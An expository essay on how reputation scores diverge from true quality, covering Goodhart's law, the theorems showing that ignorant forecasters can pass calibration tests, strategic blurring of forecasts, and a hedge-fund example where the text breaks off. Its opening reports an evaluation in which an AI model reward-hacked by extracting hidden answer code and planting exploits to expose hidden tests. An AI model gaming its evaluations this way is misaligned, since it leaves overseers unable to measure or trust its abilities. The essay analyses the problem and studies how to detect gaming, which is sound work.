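# Reputation scores and true quality: how scores are gamed, and how to tell skill from luck and imitation

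## What a score measures and why it can part from quality

A reputation score is a number, computed from an agent's record, that other people rely on when they cannot see how good the agent is. Examples include chess ratings, sellers' feedback percentages, forecasters' accuracy figures and language models' results on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. Users of a score care about *true quality*, which is how well the agent does what they want done, whether or not the score reflects it. The agent also cares about *standing*, which is the rank, trust, money or access that the score brings. Because standing depends on the score, an agent can benefit from *gaming*, which means raising its score in ways that do not raise its quality to match.

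In a recent case, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and elsewhere it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. When METR marked such attempts as failures, its estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. When it discarded them, it had no data for several of the long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400).

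METR considers none of these figures robust. The Decoder, a news site, compared them with the result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was at least 16 hours. The same record therefore puts GPT-5.6 Sol either below Mythos Preview, at 11 hours, or far above it, at 270. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer, so comparisons in that range are unreliable anyway. METR judged from the long-term trend and from other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, that the model's software skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. If so, most of the difference between 11 and 270 hours does not reflect quality.

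### The parts of a score

A simple way to write this down is

$$S = Q + L + G$$

where $S$ is the score, $Q$ the contribution of true quality, $L$ luck and $G$ gaming. Luck is whatever chance contributed: which questions came up, which opponent had a cold. It can be negative, and it averages out. With four times as many independent tasks, the typical error in an average score halves. What remains after enough tasks is the part of performance that would recur on fresh tasks of the same kind, and for an honest agent that part is *stable ability*. Gaming does not average out, because an agent that has found the answer key today will probably find it again tomorrow. A long record can therefore be almost free of luck and still mislead.

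Economists use close relatives of this equation. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) has an outcome equal to ability plus effective effort plus noise, where the evaluator may well value the effort. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, treat the extra effort as pure gaming and spell out its size. In their model an agent produces the observable action

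$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here $\eta$ is what the agent would do if nothing depended on it, $m$ is how easy the data are to manipulate, $\beta$ is how strongly decisions respond to the data, and $\gamma$ is the individual agent's gaming ability. If everybody had the same $\gamma$, gaming would raise all scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. When $\gamma$ varies, gaming makes scores less informative, because an observer cannot separate differences in $\gamma$ from differences in $\eta$. This loss of information grows as people put more weight on the score, which is to say as $\beta$ rises.

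In an example from Frankel and Kartik, one extra point of score predicts one extra point of quality before anything depends on the score. Once decisions follow the score, a point predicts less. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating might settle on a weight of 0.7, at which a point of score also predicts 0.7 points of quality. They prove that she does better by committing to a lower weight, say 0.6. Agents then game less, and a point of score predicts about 0.75 points of quality. She has to keep the weight at 0.6 even though a point now predicts more than that, which a bank or college competing with others may be unable to do.

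### Why a high score may mislead

The equation leaves open how an agent came by its high score, and the explanations call for different remedies.

A forecaster can get a high score through luck, without any misconduct. In the essay *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a user of the forecasting site Good Judgement Open reports that his rank varied from the top 0.1% to significantly below average, depending on the set of questions. His best result came on a dozen questions where his forecast had been closer to the outcome than the crowd's every time.

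Selecting the best of many attempts makes a lucky score almost certain. Suppose a system answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run. Its score on a test of 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If its owner runs ten such tests, with independent luck, and publishes the best result, the expected score is about 77%, and all seven extra points are luck. When the choice is among *different* agents, part of the gain is real because some agents are better than others. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) models the score as quality plus independent noise and notes that the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. A fixed share $\rho^2$ of the gain is real, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, and the rest is noise. The paper labels the noise "pure gaming", although no one in the model manipulates a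 score.

An agent can also be a *mimic*, someone who lacks the ability being scored but produces the record of a person who has it. Pooled forecasts tend to be more accurate than the individual forecasts that go into them, so a forecaster who copies the crowd's median on every question will usually outscore most of the crowd without judging anything himself. His record will hold up for as long as there is a crowd to copy.

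Finally, the ability may be real but *local*, confined to the tasks, formats or topics in the test. *General* ability carries over to different kinds of task. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high result on it cannot show that performance will survive when the distribution shifts. The line between local ability and gaming is blurry. A student who drills past papers acquires local ability, and whether the drilling counts as gaming depends on how much of the subject she learns from it.

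### Ten hours to spend

Suppose two analysts, Mira and Tom, each have ten hours before an assessment. Mira starts with a quality of 60 and Tom with 52, and without gaming or luck their scores would equal their quality. An hour spent improving the work adds 2 points to both quality and score. An hour spent gaming the score adds 3 points to it and none to quality.

| How they spend the hours | Mira: quality / score | Tom: quality / score |
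|---|---|---|
| Both improve their work | 80 / 80 | 72 / 72 |
| Mira improves her work, Tom games | 80 / 80 | 52 / 82 |
| Both game | 60 / 90 | 52 / 82 |

Each hour that Tom moves from work to gaming raises his score by one point and lowers his quality by two. If Mira does no gaming, he overtakes her once he has moved more than eight hours. If gaming had added 2.8 points an hour or less, he could not have overtaken her, though at any rate above 2 he would still have raised his own score by gaming. In the last row the ranking is correct, so a user who only wants to pick the better analyst loses nothing, but each analyst's quality is 20 points lower than it would have been without gaming.

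Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study the general form of this choice, in which an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among activities that an evaluator sees only through their effects. In their classroom example, a student is marked on a test and homework. Studying improves both marks at a rate of 2, while cheating on the test improves only the test mark at a rate of 3, and copying homework improves only the homework mark at a rate of 3. Cheating raises either mark faster, but the teacher can still weight the marks so that studying raises the combined score most. With equal weights and constant returns, an hour of study adds 4 points and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3. Such weights exist when it takes more than an hour of cheating to match the effect of an hour of study on both marks. Here it takes 2/3 of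 an hour on the test plus 2/3 on the homework. If each kind of cheating improved its mark at a rate of 5, it would take only 4/5 of an hour, and no rule that rewards higher marks could induce the student to spend all her time studying. The result assumes that the evaluator knows these rates, which in practice she often has to guess.

### Hidden type and hidden action

Mira and Tom's assessor wanted to find the better analyst and to get good work out of both. Reputation systems do both jobs too. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) separates them by what the buyer cannot see, though most real cases mix the two. Under *hidden information*, sellers differ in some fixed trait, called their type. For example, a chef either has a talent for recipes or doesn't. Past meals are evidence of her talent, and her reputation is the buyer's belief about it. Under *hidden action*, all chefs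 are alike, but each can buy fresh ingredients or cheap ones, and the diner cannot check. Reputation is then a belief about what the chef will choose, and it gives her a reason to choose well because bad meals today lose her customers later. If cheap ingredients save her 5 dollars today but lose her future business worth 8 dollars, she buys the fresh ones.

Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, call the two jobs of reputation signalling, which reveals a seller's fixed traits, and sanctioning, which discourages bad conduct through the threat of lost business. A web service runs every request through the same program, so one client's bad experience is evidence about the next client's. A barber decides with each customer how much care to take, so a sloppy shave on Monday need not predict Tuesday's. A clean record that reflects a fixed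 trait therefore remains informative even if the seller is about to retire, but one that reflects good conduct under the threat of lost business is weak evidence of what she will do once the threat is gone.

### What Goodhart's law covers

The gap between scores and quality is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with rewording the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularising his version.

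Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can separate a measure from its goal. *Regressional* failure occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. *Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. *Causal* failure occurs when someone intervenes on the measure, or on something linked to it, and this does not advance the goal. *Adversarial* failure occurs when another agent with its own aims exploits the measure.

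*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, disputes that the regressional kind belongs under Goodhart's law at all. It argues that height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability before anyone selects on it and no worse a guide afterwards, since a seven-foot player is still better on average than a shorter one. The objection seems right for the purpose of reading scores. Noise is present whether or not anyone aims at the measure, and one can correct for it, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, with ordinary Bayesian estimation, which pulls an extreme score back towards the average. There is no such routine correction for an opponent who adapts.

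Goodhart's law also gives no magnitudes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the error in the measure takes extreme values. They call the law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case, in which quality and error are both normally distributed, quality varies more, and only agents whose score exceeds a threshold $m$ are kept. As $m$ rises, so does the average quality of the agents kept. If error is independent of quality and has half its variance, that average approaches $\frac{2}{3}m$. Among those agents, though, the correlation between score and quality falls towards zero. Choosing from the top of such a ranking is therefore sound, but the order within the top is a poor guide to who is better.

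When the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, selecting for higher scores can lower quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors go together with low quality, and selecting ever higher scores drives average quality down to its minimum. A test with an exploitable bug plausibly resembles this case, since the gain from the bug may be unrelated to how good the agent is. Neither theorem includes an adversary who responds to the rule.

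Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure when people try to raise their scores on it. A score can also mislead when nobody is trying to raise it, because the benchmark was too narrow from the start or because a run was lucky. And people can respond to a target without corrupting it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a student who studies harder because of the exam is doing what the teacher hoped.

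### The basic tools

The *Brier score* grades probability forecasts by their squared error. For a forecast of 70%:

If the event happens: $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$

If it does not: $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$

A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. (Some sites add up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.) The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$, she expects

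$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

She cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest at $p = q$. If she believes the probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. Properness concerns only the expected score. It does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy when the prize goes to whoever ranks first, and it does not make scores on different questions comparable. As *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out, anyone can approach a perfect score by answering "no" the day before a question closes on an event that has not happened.

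*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

Where agents meet in pairs, as chess players do, or as language models do when people vote for the better of two answers, a *Bradley-Terry score* turns the results into strengths. The model gives each agent a positive strength $s$ and sets

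$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

An agent of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four. Statisticians fit the strengths that best account for the observed wins. The score measures an agent's tendency to win the comparisons as judged, so if voters like confident prose, writing confidently raises an agent's score.

A *held-out test* uses material that the agent has neither seen nor been able to optimise against. The second condition is harder to meet, because a developer who submits fifty versions to a secret test and keeps the best has optimised against it without seeing a question. A held-out test guards against memorised answers, but it does not show whether the ability is general if its tasks resemble the practice tasks.

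### Scores in the making of AI systems

Scores help shape an AI system's skill, whereas a chess player's score comes after the skill. Developers train models by repeatedly adjusting them towards whatever raises a reward, then choose among versions partly by benchmark results. This can create a gap between score and quality even when nobody intends to deceive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model (a program trained to predict which answers deserve high marks) may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its marks then yields longer answers that are no better.

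The same paper did not cover the adversarial case, in which a system manipulates its measure, because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to attempt it. It warned that its results might not hold once models were. GPT-5.6 Sol manipulated its measure in this way in METR's tests, at least at the evaluation stage. This kind of gaming, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the intended task, is called *reward hacking*.

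## Can a test of forecasts tell an expert from an impostor?

An AI system can cheat on a test by finding the answer key, but no answer key exists yet for tomorrow's weather, so forecasting seems a fairer test. Suppose Bob claims to know the probability of rain each day, and Alice, who knows nothing about the weather, wants to check his claim. Each evening he states the probability of rain the next day, and after some months she compares his forecasts with the weather and passes or fails him. She wants a test that an informed forecaster will almost certainly pass and an ignorant one will probably fail.

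Since 1998 economists and statisticians have proved that, under fairly general assumptions, no test of forecasts can tell an expert from an impostor. If Bob knows how Alice will test him, he can draw his forecasts at random with carefully chosen probabilities and pass about as reliably as an expert, whatever the weather does.

### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration is the obvious thing to test. Alice's measure of Bob's calibration error is

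$$K = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\lvert r(d) - d\rvert$$

where $T$ is the number of days, $n(d)$ the number of days on which Bob's forecast was $d$, and $r(d)$ the share of those days on which it rained. A forecaster who states the true probabilities will bring $K$ close to zero in the long run. The test also catches real mistakes. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of this literature, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

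$K$ can also rank a less useful forecaster above a more useful one. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day has $K = 0$, and so does one who predicts every day correctly with certainty. A third, who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one, has $K = 0.1$, although his forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%. The Brier score ranks the three sensibly, giving them 0.25, 0 and 0.01 respectively. But the first forecaster had to know that it rains half the time. Someone who knows nothing, in a climate that may change tomorrow, would seem bound to score badly on $K$.

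Bob is bound to fail if his rule involves no chance. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the weather. Nature can work out each of Bob's forecasts beforehand, send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 points, and $K$ never falls below 0.5. Foster and Vohra proved that Bob can avoid this by using a random rule, based only on past forecasts and past weather, that brings $K$ as close to zero as he likes on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. This works even if Nature knows the rule, as long as it doesn't know the next random draw.

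Bob can hedge by choosing at random between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose he forecasts in steps of 10 points, and so far it has rained on 46% of the days when he said 40% and also on 46% of the days when he said 50%. Rain tomorrow would worsen his record on 40% days if he says 40%, but improve his record on 50% days if he says 50%. Dry weather would do the reverse. He therefore says 40% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6. Measured in squared error, the expected damage to his record then exceeds the expected improvement by the same small amount whether it rains or not, so even an adversary who controlled the weather would gain nothing by choosing one over the other. The amount shrinks as the steps get finer. Bob can always find either such a pair or a forecast whose record is exactly right, because it can't rain too rarely on days when he said 0% or too often on days when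 he said 100%.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, writes up a shorter proof that he first gave in 1995 and shows how many days Bob needs. If Bob uses $N$ evenly spaced forecasts, $N^3$ days are enough to bring the expected value of $K$ down to $1/N$. That is 1,000 days for an error of 10 points and a million days for an error of one point. To get this bound, Hart first considers a forecaster who knows the true probability each day and rounds it. Rounding costs him at most $1/(2N)$, and chance deviations add at most

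$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}$$

which also equals $1/(2N)$ when $T = N^3$. Hart then proves that a forecaster who knows nothing can secure the same bound, so the impostor's guarantee takes no longer to work than the expert's. (How long a record must be when nobody is strategic is a separate statistical question.) According to Hart, several journals turned Foster and Vohra's paper away on the ground that the result "cannot be true", and seven years passed between the technical report and publication.

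### The general theorem

Alice can't reliably expose an ignorant forecaster by adding checks for patterns that calibration misses. Suppose the weather repeats the cycle dry, dry, wet, wet. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, even though it always rains after two dry days in a row. Alice could check those days separately and then add further checks, but Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that an ignorant forecaster can pass, in the long run, every check of this kind that a computer could carry out.

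In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) let Alice use any rule that turns a finite record of forecasts and outcomes into a pass or a fail, not just a calibration test. If the rule passes an informed forecaster with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the true process is, then an ignorant forecaster has a randomized strategy that passes with essentially the same probability on every sequence of outcomes.

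A race between ten horses illustrates how an impostor can pass a test. Alice asks Bob for each horse's probability of winning and fails him if the horse he rated lowest wins. If several horses tie for lowest, the one with the lowest number counts. An informed forecaster passes with at least 90% probability, because the least likely of ten horses has at most a 10% chance of winning. If Bob knows nothing, any fixed forecast fails when the wrong horse wins. But he can pick one horse at random, give it 1%, and give each of the others 11%. He then has a 90% chance of passing, whichever horse wins.

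Finding the right odds is much harder for longer records and arbitrary tests, but we can prove they exist. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) give a compact version of the proof in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*. A *theory* here is a complete account of how the data arise that gives a probability for every possible sequence.

1. Bob and Nature play a zero-sum game. Bob draws a theory from a distribution $\zeta$ of his choice, and Nature chooses the true process $\mu$. Let $F(\zeta,\mu)$ be the probability that Bob passes. He wants it high and Nature wants it low.
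2. Suppose Nature moves first and Bob sees $\mu$. He announces $\mu$ as his theory. Because Alice's test passes the truth, he passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Nature cannot prevent this by choosing between processes at random, since a lottery over processes is itself a process, and Bob can announce that.
3. By the minimax theorem, Bob does equally well when he has to move first:

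$$\sup_\zeta \min_\mu F(\zeta,\mu) = \min_\mu \sup_\zeta F(\zeta,\mu) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

4. Bob therefore has one distribution $\zeta$ that passes with probability above $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ against every process, where $\delta$ is as small as he likes. Some processes produce a particular sequence with certainty, so the guarantee holds for every sequence.

The third step is crucial, and it isn't obvious. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows her opponent's habits can always at least break even on average. It takes an argument to show that playing each hand with probability one third breaks even on average against every opponent, which no single hand does. Sandroni uses Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem, which also requires the set of processes to be convex (it contains every lottery over its members) and compact (roughly, it includes its own limits). The probability of passing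 must also vary continuously with Nature's choice, which a fixed end date ensures.

### What the theorem assumes

Sandroni's result depends on the following conditions.

- Alice reaches her verdict after a fixed number of periods, using only the forecasts Bob actually made and the outcomes that actually occurred.
- She rules out no process in advance. Whatever process generates the data, a forecaster who states its probabilities passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
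- Bob knows the test.
- Bob may randomise, and the outcomes do not depend on draws he has yet to make.
- Bob has unlimited computing power.

Some of these matter less than they seem to, including the end date. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) shows that even if Alice could examine an infinite record, Bob could pass any test of day-by-day forecasts that belongs to the Borel functions, a very broad mathematical class. Proving that tests outside this class exist requires the axiom of choice, which gives Alice no procedure to follow.

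Drawing the test at random from a set doesn't help much either. Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that if each test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, a random mixture of the tests does too, so Bob can prepare for the mixture if he knows the odds of each test being drawn. No strategy passes every test of this kind at once, so a tester who keeps the odds secret has some protection.

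A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, does not solve the problem either, because Alice needs a pass mark. A score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect on tosses of a fair coin, but it is very poor on weather that strictly alternates. Alice can't set the mark because she doesn't know how predictable the weather is.

### Asking for the whole theory in advance

Day-by-day forecasts show only a small part of what Bob claims to know. If Monday is wet, Alice learns his forecast for Tuesday, but not what he would have forecast after a dry Monday. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test in which Bob must hand over his complete theory before the first day, with a probability of rain after every possible history. The test passes the true theory with probability one, and no random choice of theories is sure to pass it.

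Alice starts with a fixed list of infinite weather sequences $s^1, s^2, \ldots$ that come arbitrarily close to every other sequence, such as the sequences that are dry from some day onwards. For each $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and each $s^i$, she marks the set of sequences that agree with $s^i$ for the first $t$ days. She chooses $t$ large enough that Bob's theory gives this set, excluding $s^i$ itself, a probability of at most $1/2^{k+i}$. For each $k$, the marked sets without the listed sequences then have a total probability of at most $1/2^k$. Alice fails Bob if the actual weather is not on the list but falls within a marked set for every $k$. Under Bob's theory, the probability of this is at most $1/2^k$ for every $k$, so it is zero, and an informed Bob passes.

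If an ignorant Bob draws his theory at random, the size of the marked sets depends on which theory he draws, but they always surround the same listed sequences. Small enough sets around those sequences lie inside the marked sets of nearly all the theories he might have drawn. If the weather falls in such small sets for every $k$, he fails with probability one.

The guarantee this gives Alice is weak. Whatever random strategy Bob uses, he fails on some weather. The set of such weather is large in a topological sense, but that does not determine how probable it is. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail or that a theory that passes resembles the truth, and they do not recommend the test. They also cite a result that, for any test that passes the truth and any finite list of processes, Bob has a strategy that will very probably pass if one of those processes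 generates the data. A version of the test can fail a theory in finite time, but Foster and Vohra warn in their survey that the wait may be extremely long.

The requirement is also hard for Bob to meet. Thirty days have more than a billion possible histories of wet and dry, so only a forecaster who works from a formula or program could hand over a theory.

### Admitting fewer theories

Alice's test works much better if she already knows something about the process. Suppose she and Bob agree that each day is an independent toss of the same biased coin, and Bob claims to know the bias. She asks him to state it before the first toss and passes him if the share of heads in 10,000 tosses comes within two percentage points of his number. If he knows the bias, he passes more than 99.9% of the time, because the standard deviation of that share is at most half a percentage point. If he doesn't, he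 has to guess, and when the bias could be anything, no way of guessing guarantees him more than about a 4% chance of passing.

Sandroni's proof fails here at its second step. If Nature draws the coin's bias at random, Bob cannot reply by announcing the lottery, because a lottery between two coins is not itself a coin and he has to name a single number for the bias.

The difficulty returns once Alice allows lotteries over theories. A process is *exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of its outcomes. De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable process of heads and tails is equivalent to drawing a coin's bias from some distribution and then tossing that coin forever. Alice now allows theories such as "every bias is equally likely." Sandroni and Shmaya prove that with a finite record, Bob can again pass any test that the true theory passes, even if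 the record is long enough to measure the bias as accurately as Alice likes. He can't if the record is infinite, because it determines the bias exactly and his successive forecasts reveal the whole distribution he started from. Alice can then apply a test like Olszewski and Sandroni's to the distribution and the bias.

Exchangeable processes also show that detecting ignorance differs from detecting bad forecasts. An ignorant forecaster who starts by treating all biases of the coin as equally likely will put the probability of heads on the next toss at $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, or about 70% after 70 heads in 100. His forecasts approach the expert's, yet an infinite test can tell the two apart. If Alice instead admits every process, no method of learning brings an ignorant forecaster close to the expert on all of them, but he can pass any Borel test of his daily forecasts.

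Other restrictions work too. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test by Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein for processes that a forecaster can learn from data and eventually finish learning. The expert must name a date by which she will know enough to make sharp predictions of future frequencies, and an ignorant forecaster limited to the same class of theories cannot be sure of passing. With any restriction, Alice may fail a true expert if the real process lies outside the class she admitted. For example, the coin test above would fail an expert who correctly said that the coin's bias drifts.

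### Comparing rivals

Alice often needs only to choose between forecasters. Suppose Carol also gives a forecast each evening, at the same time as Bob. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, multiply together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the products are $f$ for Carol and $g$ for Bob, Carol's rank is

$$\frac{f}{f+g}$$

Suppose Carol forecasts a 70% chance of rain every day, Bob forecasts 50%, and it rains on 7 days out of 10. Then $f = 0.7^7 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.0022$ and $g = 0.5^{10} \approx 0.0010$, so Carol's rank is about 0.69. If the same pattern continues for 100 days, her rank is above 0.999.

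Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that this is essentially the only comparison with three properties. First, its result doesn't depend on who the forecasters are. Second, it ranks a forecaster low on a set of outcomes only if he gave those outcomes a correspondingly lower probability than his rival did. Third, if one forecaster gives an event a sufficiently higher probability than the other does, she must see some chance that the event occurs and the comparison ranks her correspondingly higher.

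They also bound the number of days on which an ignorant forecaster can disagree with an informed one undetected. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a number of days, the same for every pair of forecasters, such that with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, either the two forecasts differ by less than $\varepsilon$ on all but that many days, or the informed forecaster's rank settles above $1-\varepsilon$. Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that an earlier test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, which uses the same ratio, can make large errors because it declares a winner on the slightest lead.

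Feinberg and Stewart proposed a different comparison, called *cross-calibration*. Alice checks how often it rained on the days when Carol said 70% and Bob said 40%. If Carol is informed, it will have rained on about 70% of those days, and Bob fails. According to Kavaler and Smorodinsky, an informed forecaster is certain to pass this test in the long run whatever the others do, while an ignorant one has a chance of passing only for a topologically small set of processes.

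Bob no longer knows his test in full, because Carol's forecasts are part of it. If he knew both her method and the rule of comparison, he would know the whole test, and Sandroni's theorem would apply again. Bob and Carol also have to forecast simultaneously. *Calibeating* (2022) gives a method that lets a forecaster who speaks second, with no knowledge of the weather, beat the first forecaster's Brier score in the long run by her squared calibration error. If she is perfectly calibrated, he at least matches her score.

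A comparison also doesn't show whether the winner is any good. If a fair coin decides the weather, a forecaster who always says 60% will beat one who always says 10%, though both are wrong. Foster and Vohra's survey reports Olszewski and Sandroni's result that if Alice's test is meant to pick out a forecaster who knows the truth, and none of the candidates does, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass it. Even so, comparison looks like the easiest solution for most users of forecasts. It requires no complete theories or assumptions about the weather, only a second forecaster who is worth beating and answers the same questions at the same time.

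### What an informed forecaster can hide

So far, Alice has wanted to know whether Bob is informed. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that this literature does not specify what she gains from finding out, and work on contracts that screen forecasters starts from that question. A related problem arises when the forecaster is informed but wants Alice to act in a particular way. For example, an analyst who earns a commission on one asset has a reason to bias her forecasts in its favour.

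In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026, first presented in 2024) work out how far a forecaster can go while still passing a calibration test. In their model, the user knows nothing about the process being forecast. He checks the forecaster's calibration against the record so far. If she passes, he takes her forecast at face value; if she fails, he ignores it, which leaves her much worse off. The process is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistical behaviour does not change over time and that averages over a long record converge.

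They prove that a calibrated forecaster can blur the truth but cannot exaggerate it. In one of their examples, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.8, so the true forecast is 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day. To blur it, she announces 60% on two thirds of the 80% days and one third of the 20% days, and 40% on the rest. It then rains on 60% of the days when she said 60%, because

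$$\frac{2}{3}\times 0.8 + \frac{1}{3}\times 0.2 = 0.6$$

The long-run figures for four ways of forecasting this weather are as follows.

| Forecasts | Calibration error $K$ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% after rain, 20% after a dry day (the truth) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Blurred to 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% after rain, 0% after a dry day | 0.2 | 0.20 |

A calibration test accepts the two vague forecasters and rejects the extreme one, even though the extreme one has a better Brier score than either. Only someone who knew that a Brier score of 0.16 was attainable could detect the blurring from the scores.

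The distribution of her announced forecasts must be a *mean-preserving contraction* of the distribution of the true probabilities. She may pool different true probabilities into their weighted average, in any proportions, but she may not spread them further apart. Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial platform that forecasts whether a market will be in a high or low state. The state persists from day to day with probability 0.95, so the true probability of a high state is either 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, while vague ones keep users on the site longer, looking for more information. For suitable weights on these two aims, the platform does best by announcing only 15% and 85%. When the true probability is 5%, it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% one time in nine.

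A user who acts on calibrated forecasts still has some protection, even if the forecaster is ignorant. Jain and Perchet show that, in the long run, he does at least as well as if he had always taken the single action that turned out best. But this is a low standard, since someone who always carried an umbrella, or never did, might also meet it.

### Could anyone carry out the strategies?

The minimax proofs show that a winning strategy exists, but not how to find one, and a direct search is infeasible. With eleven possible forecasts and only ten days, Bob has $11^{1023}$ deterministic strategies to mix between. A test might therefore be safe in practice even though an impostor with unlimited computing power could pass it.

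Fortnow and Vohra found a test of this sort, which Foster and Vohra describe in their survey. Alice reads the record of wet and dry days as a binary number followed by a list of its factors. If the list is correct, she fails any forecaster who had not given it a high probability. Her computation is quick. An impostor who could pass on every sequence would have to recognise correct factorisations in advance and so be able to factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Foster and Vohra conclude that one should be sceptical of a forecaster who is vastly more complicated than the simple test he passes.

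This limits the general theorem, but an impostor can still pass a calibration test by hedging between neighbouring forecasts, which takes only a tally of past results and a random number. Hart refers readers to *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) for the simplest explicit procedure. The theorems deal with worst cases, but an impostor who can pass when outcomes are chosen to defeat him can also pass when forecasting ordinary weather. If he knows how often it rains, he may not even need to randomise.

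The worst-case objection applies more strongly to the tests that are supposed to catch an impostor. A whole-theory test guarantees only that he would fail in some possible weather, which is of little use if that weather never comes.

Passing a calibration test is weaker evidence of expertise when more impostors know how to pass it. Suppose half of all candidates are informed and pass 95% of the time, while the other half are careless impostors, like Tetlock's pundits, who pass 10% of the time. A candidate who passes then has about a 90% chance of being informed. If half of the impostors hedge and pass as often as the experts do, the chance drops to 64%. If all of them hedge, it is 50%, the same as before the test.

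## Copying a good record for pay or trust

An impostor can fake calibration with almost no effort. An investment record is harder to fake, because auditors check that the money is in the fund. But a manager with no skill can still produce an excellent record for years, and Foster and Young (2007) calculate how much he can earn from it in *The Hedge Fund Game*.

A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund. Its managers typically charge "two and twenty", meaning about 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any profit above a benchmark such as the return on government bonds. Investors get audited statements of gains and losses, but many funds don't disclose what they hold. In Foster and Young's basic model, a skilled manager beats the benchmark by a fixed percentage every year. An unskilled manager cannot beat it on average with any strategy.

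### Ten good years without skill

The unskilled manager can sell insurance against an unlikely event. Suppose he runs $100 million and wants to show a return 10% above bonds. He sells options that each pay the holder $1 if a stock index closes below some level on a given day. He picks the level so that each option sells for 1/11 of a dollar, about 9.1 cents, and sells 110 million of them. This brings in $10 million, so the fund holds $110 million, exactly what he would owe if the index closed below the level. If that happens, the fund loses everything. Otherwise, he invests the $110 million in bonds for the rest of the year.

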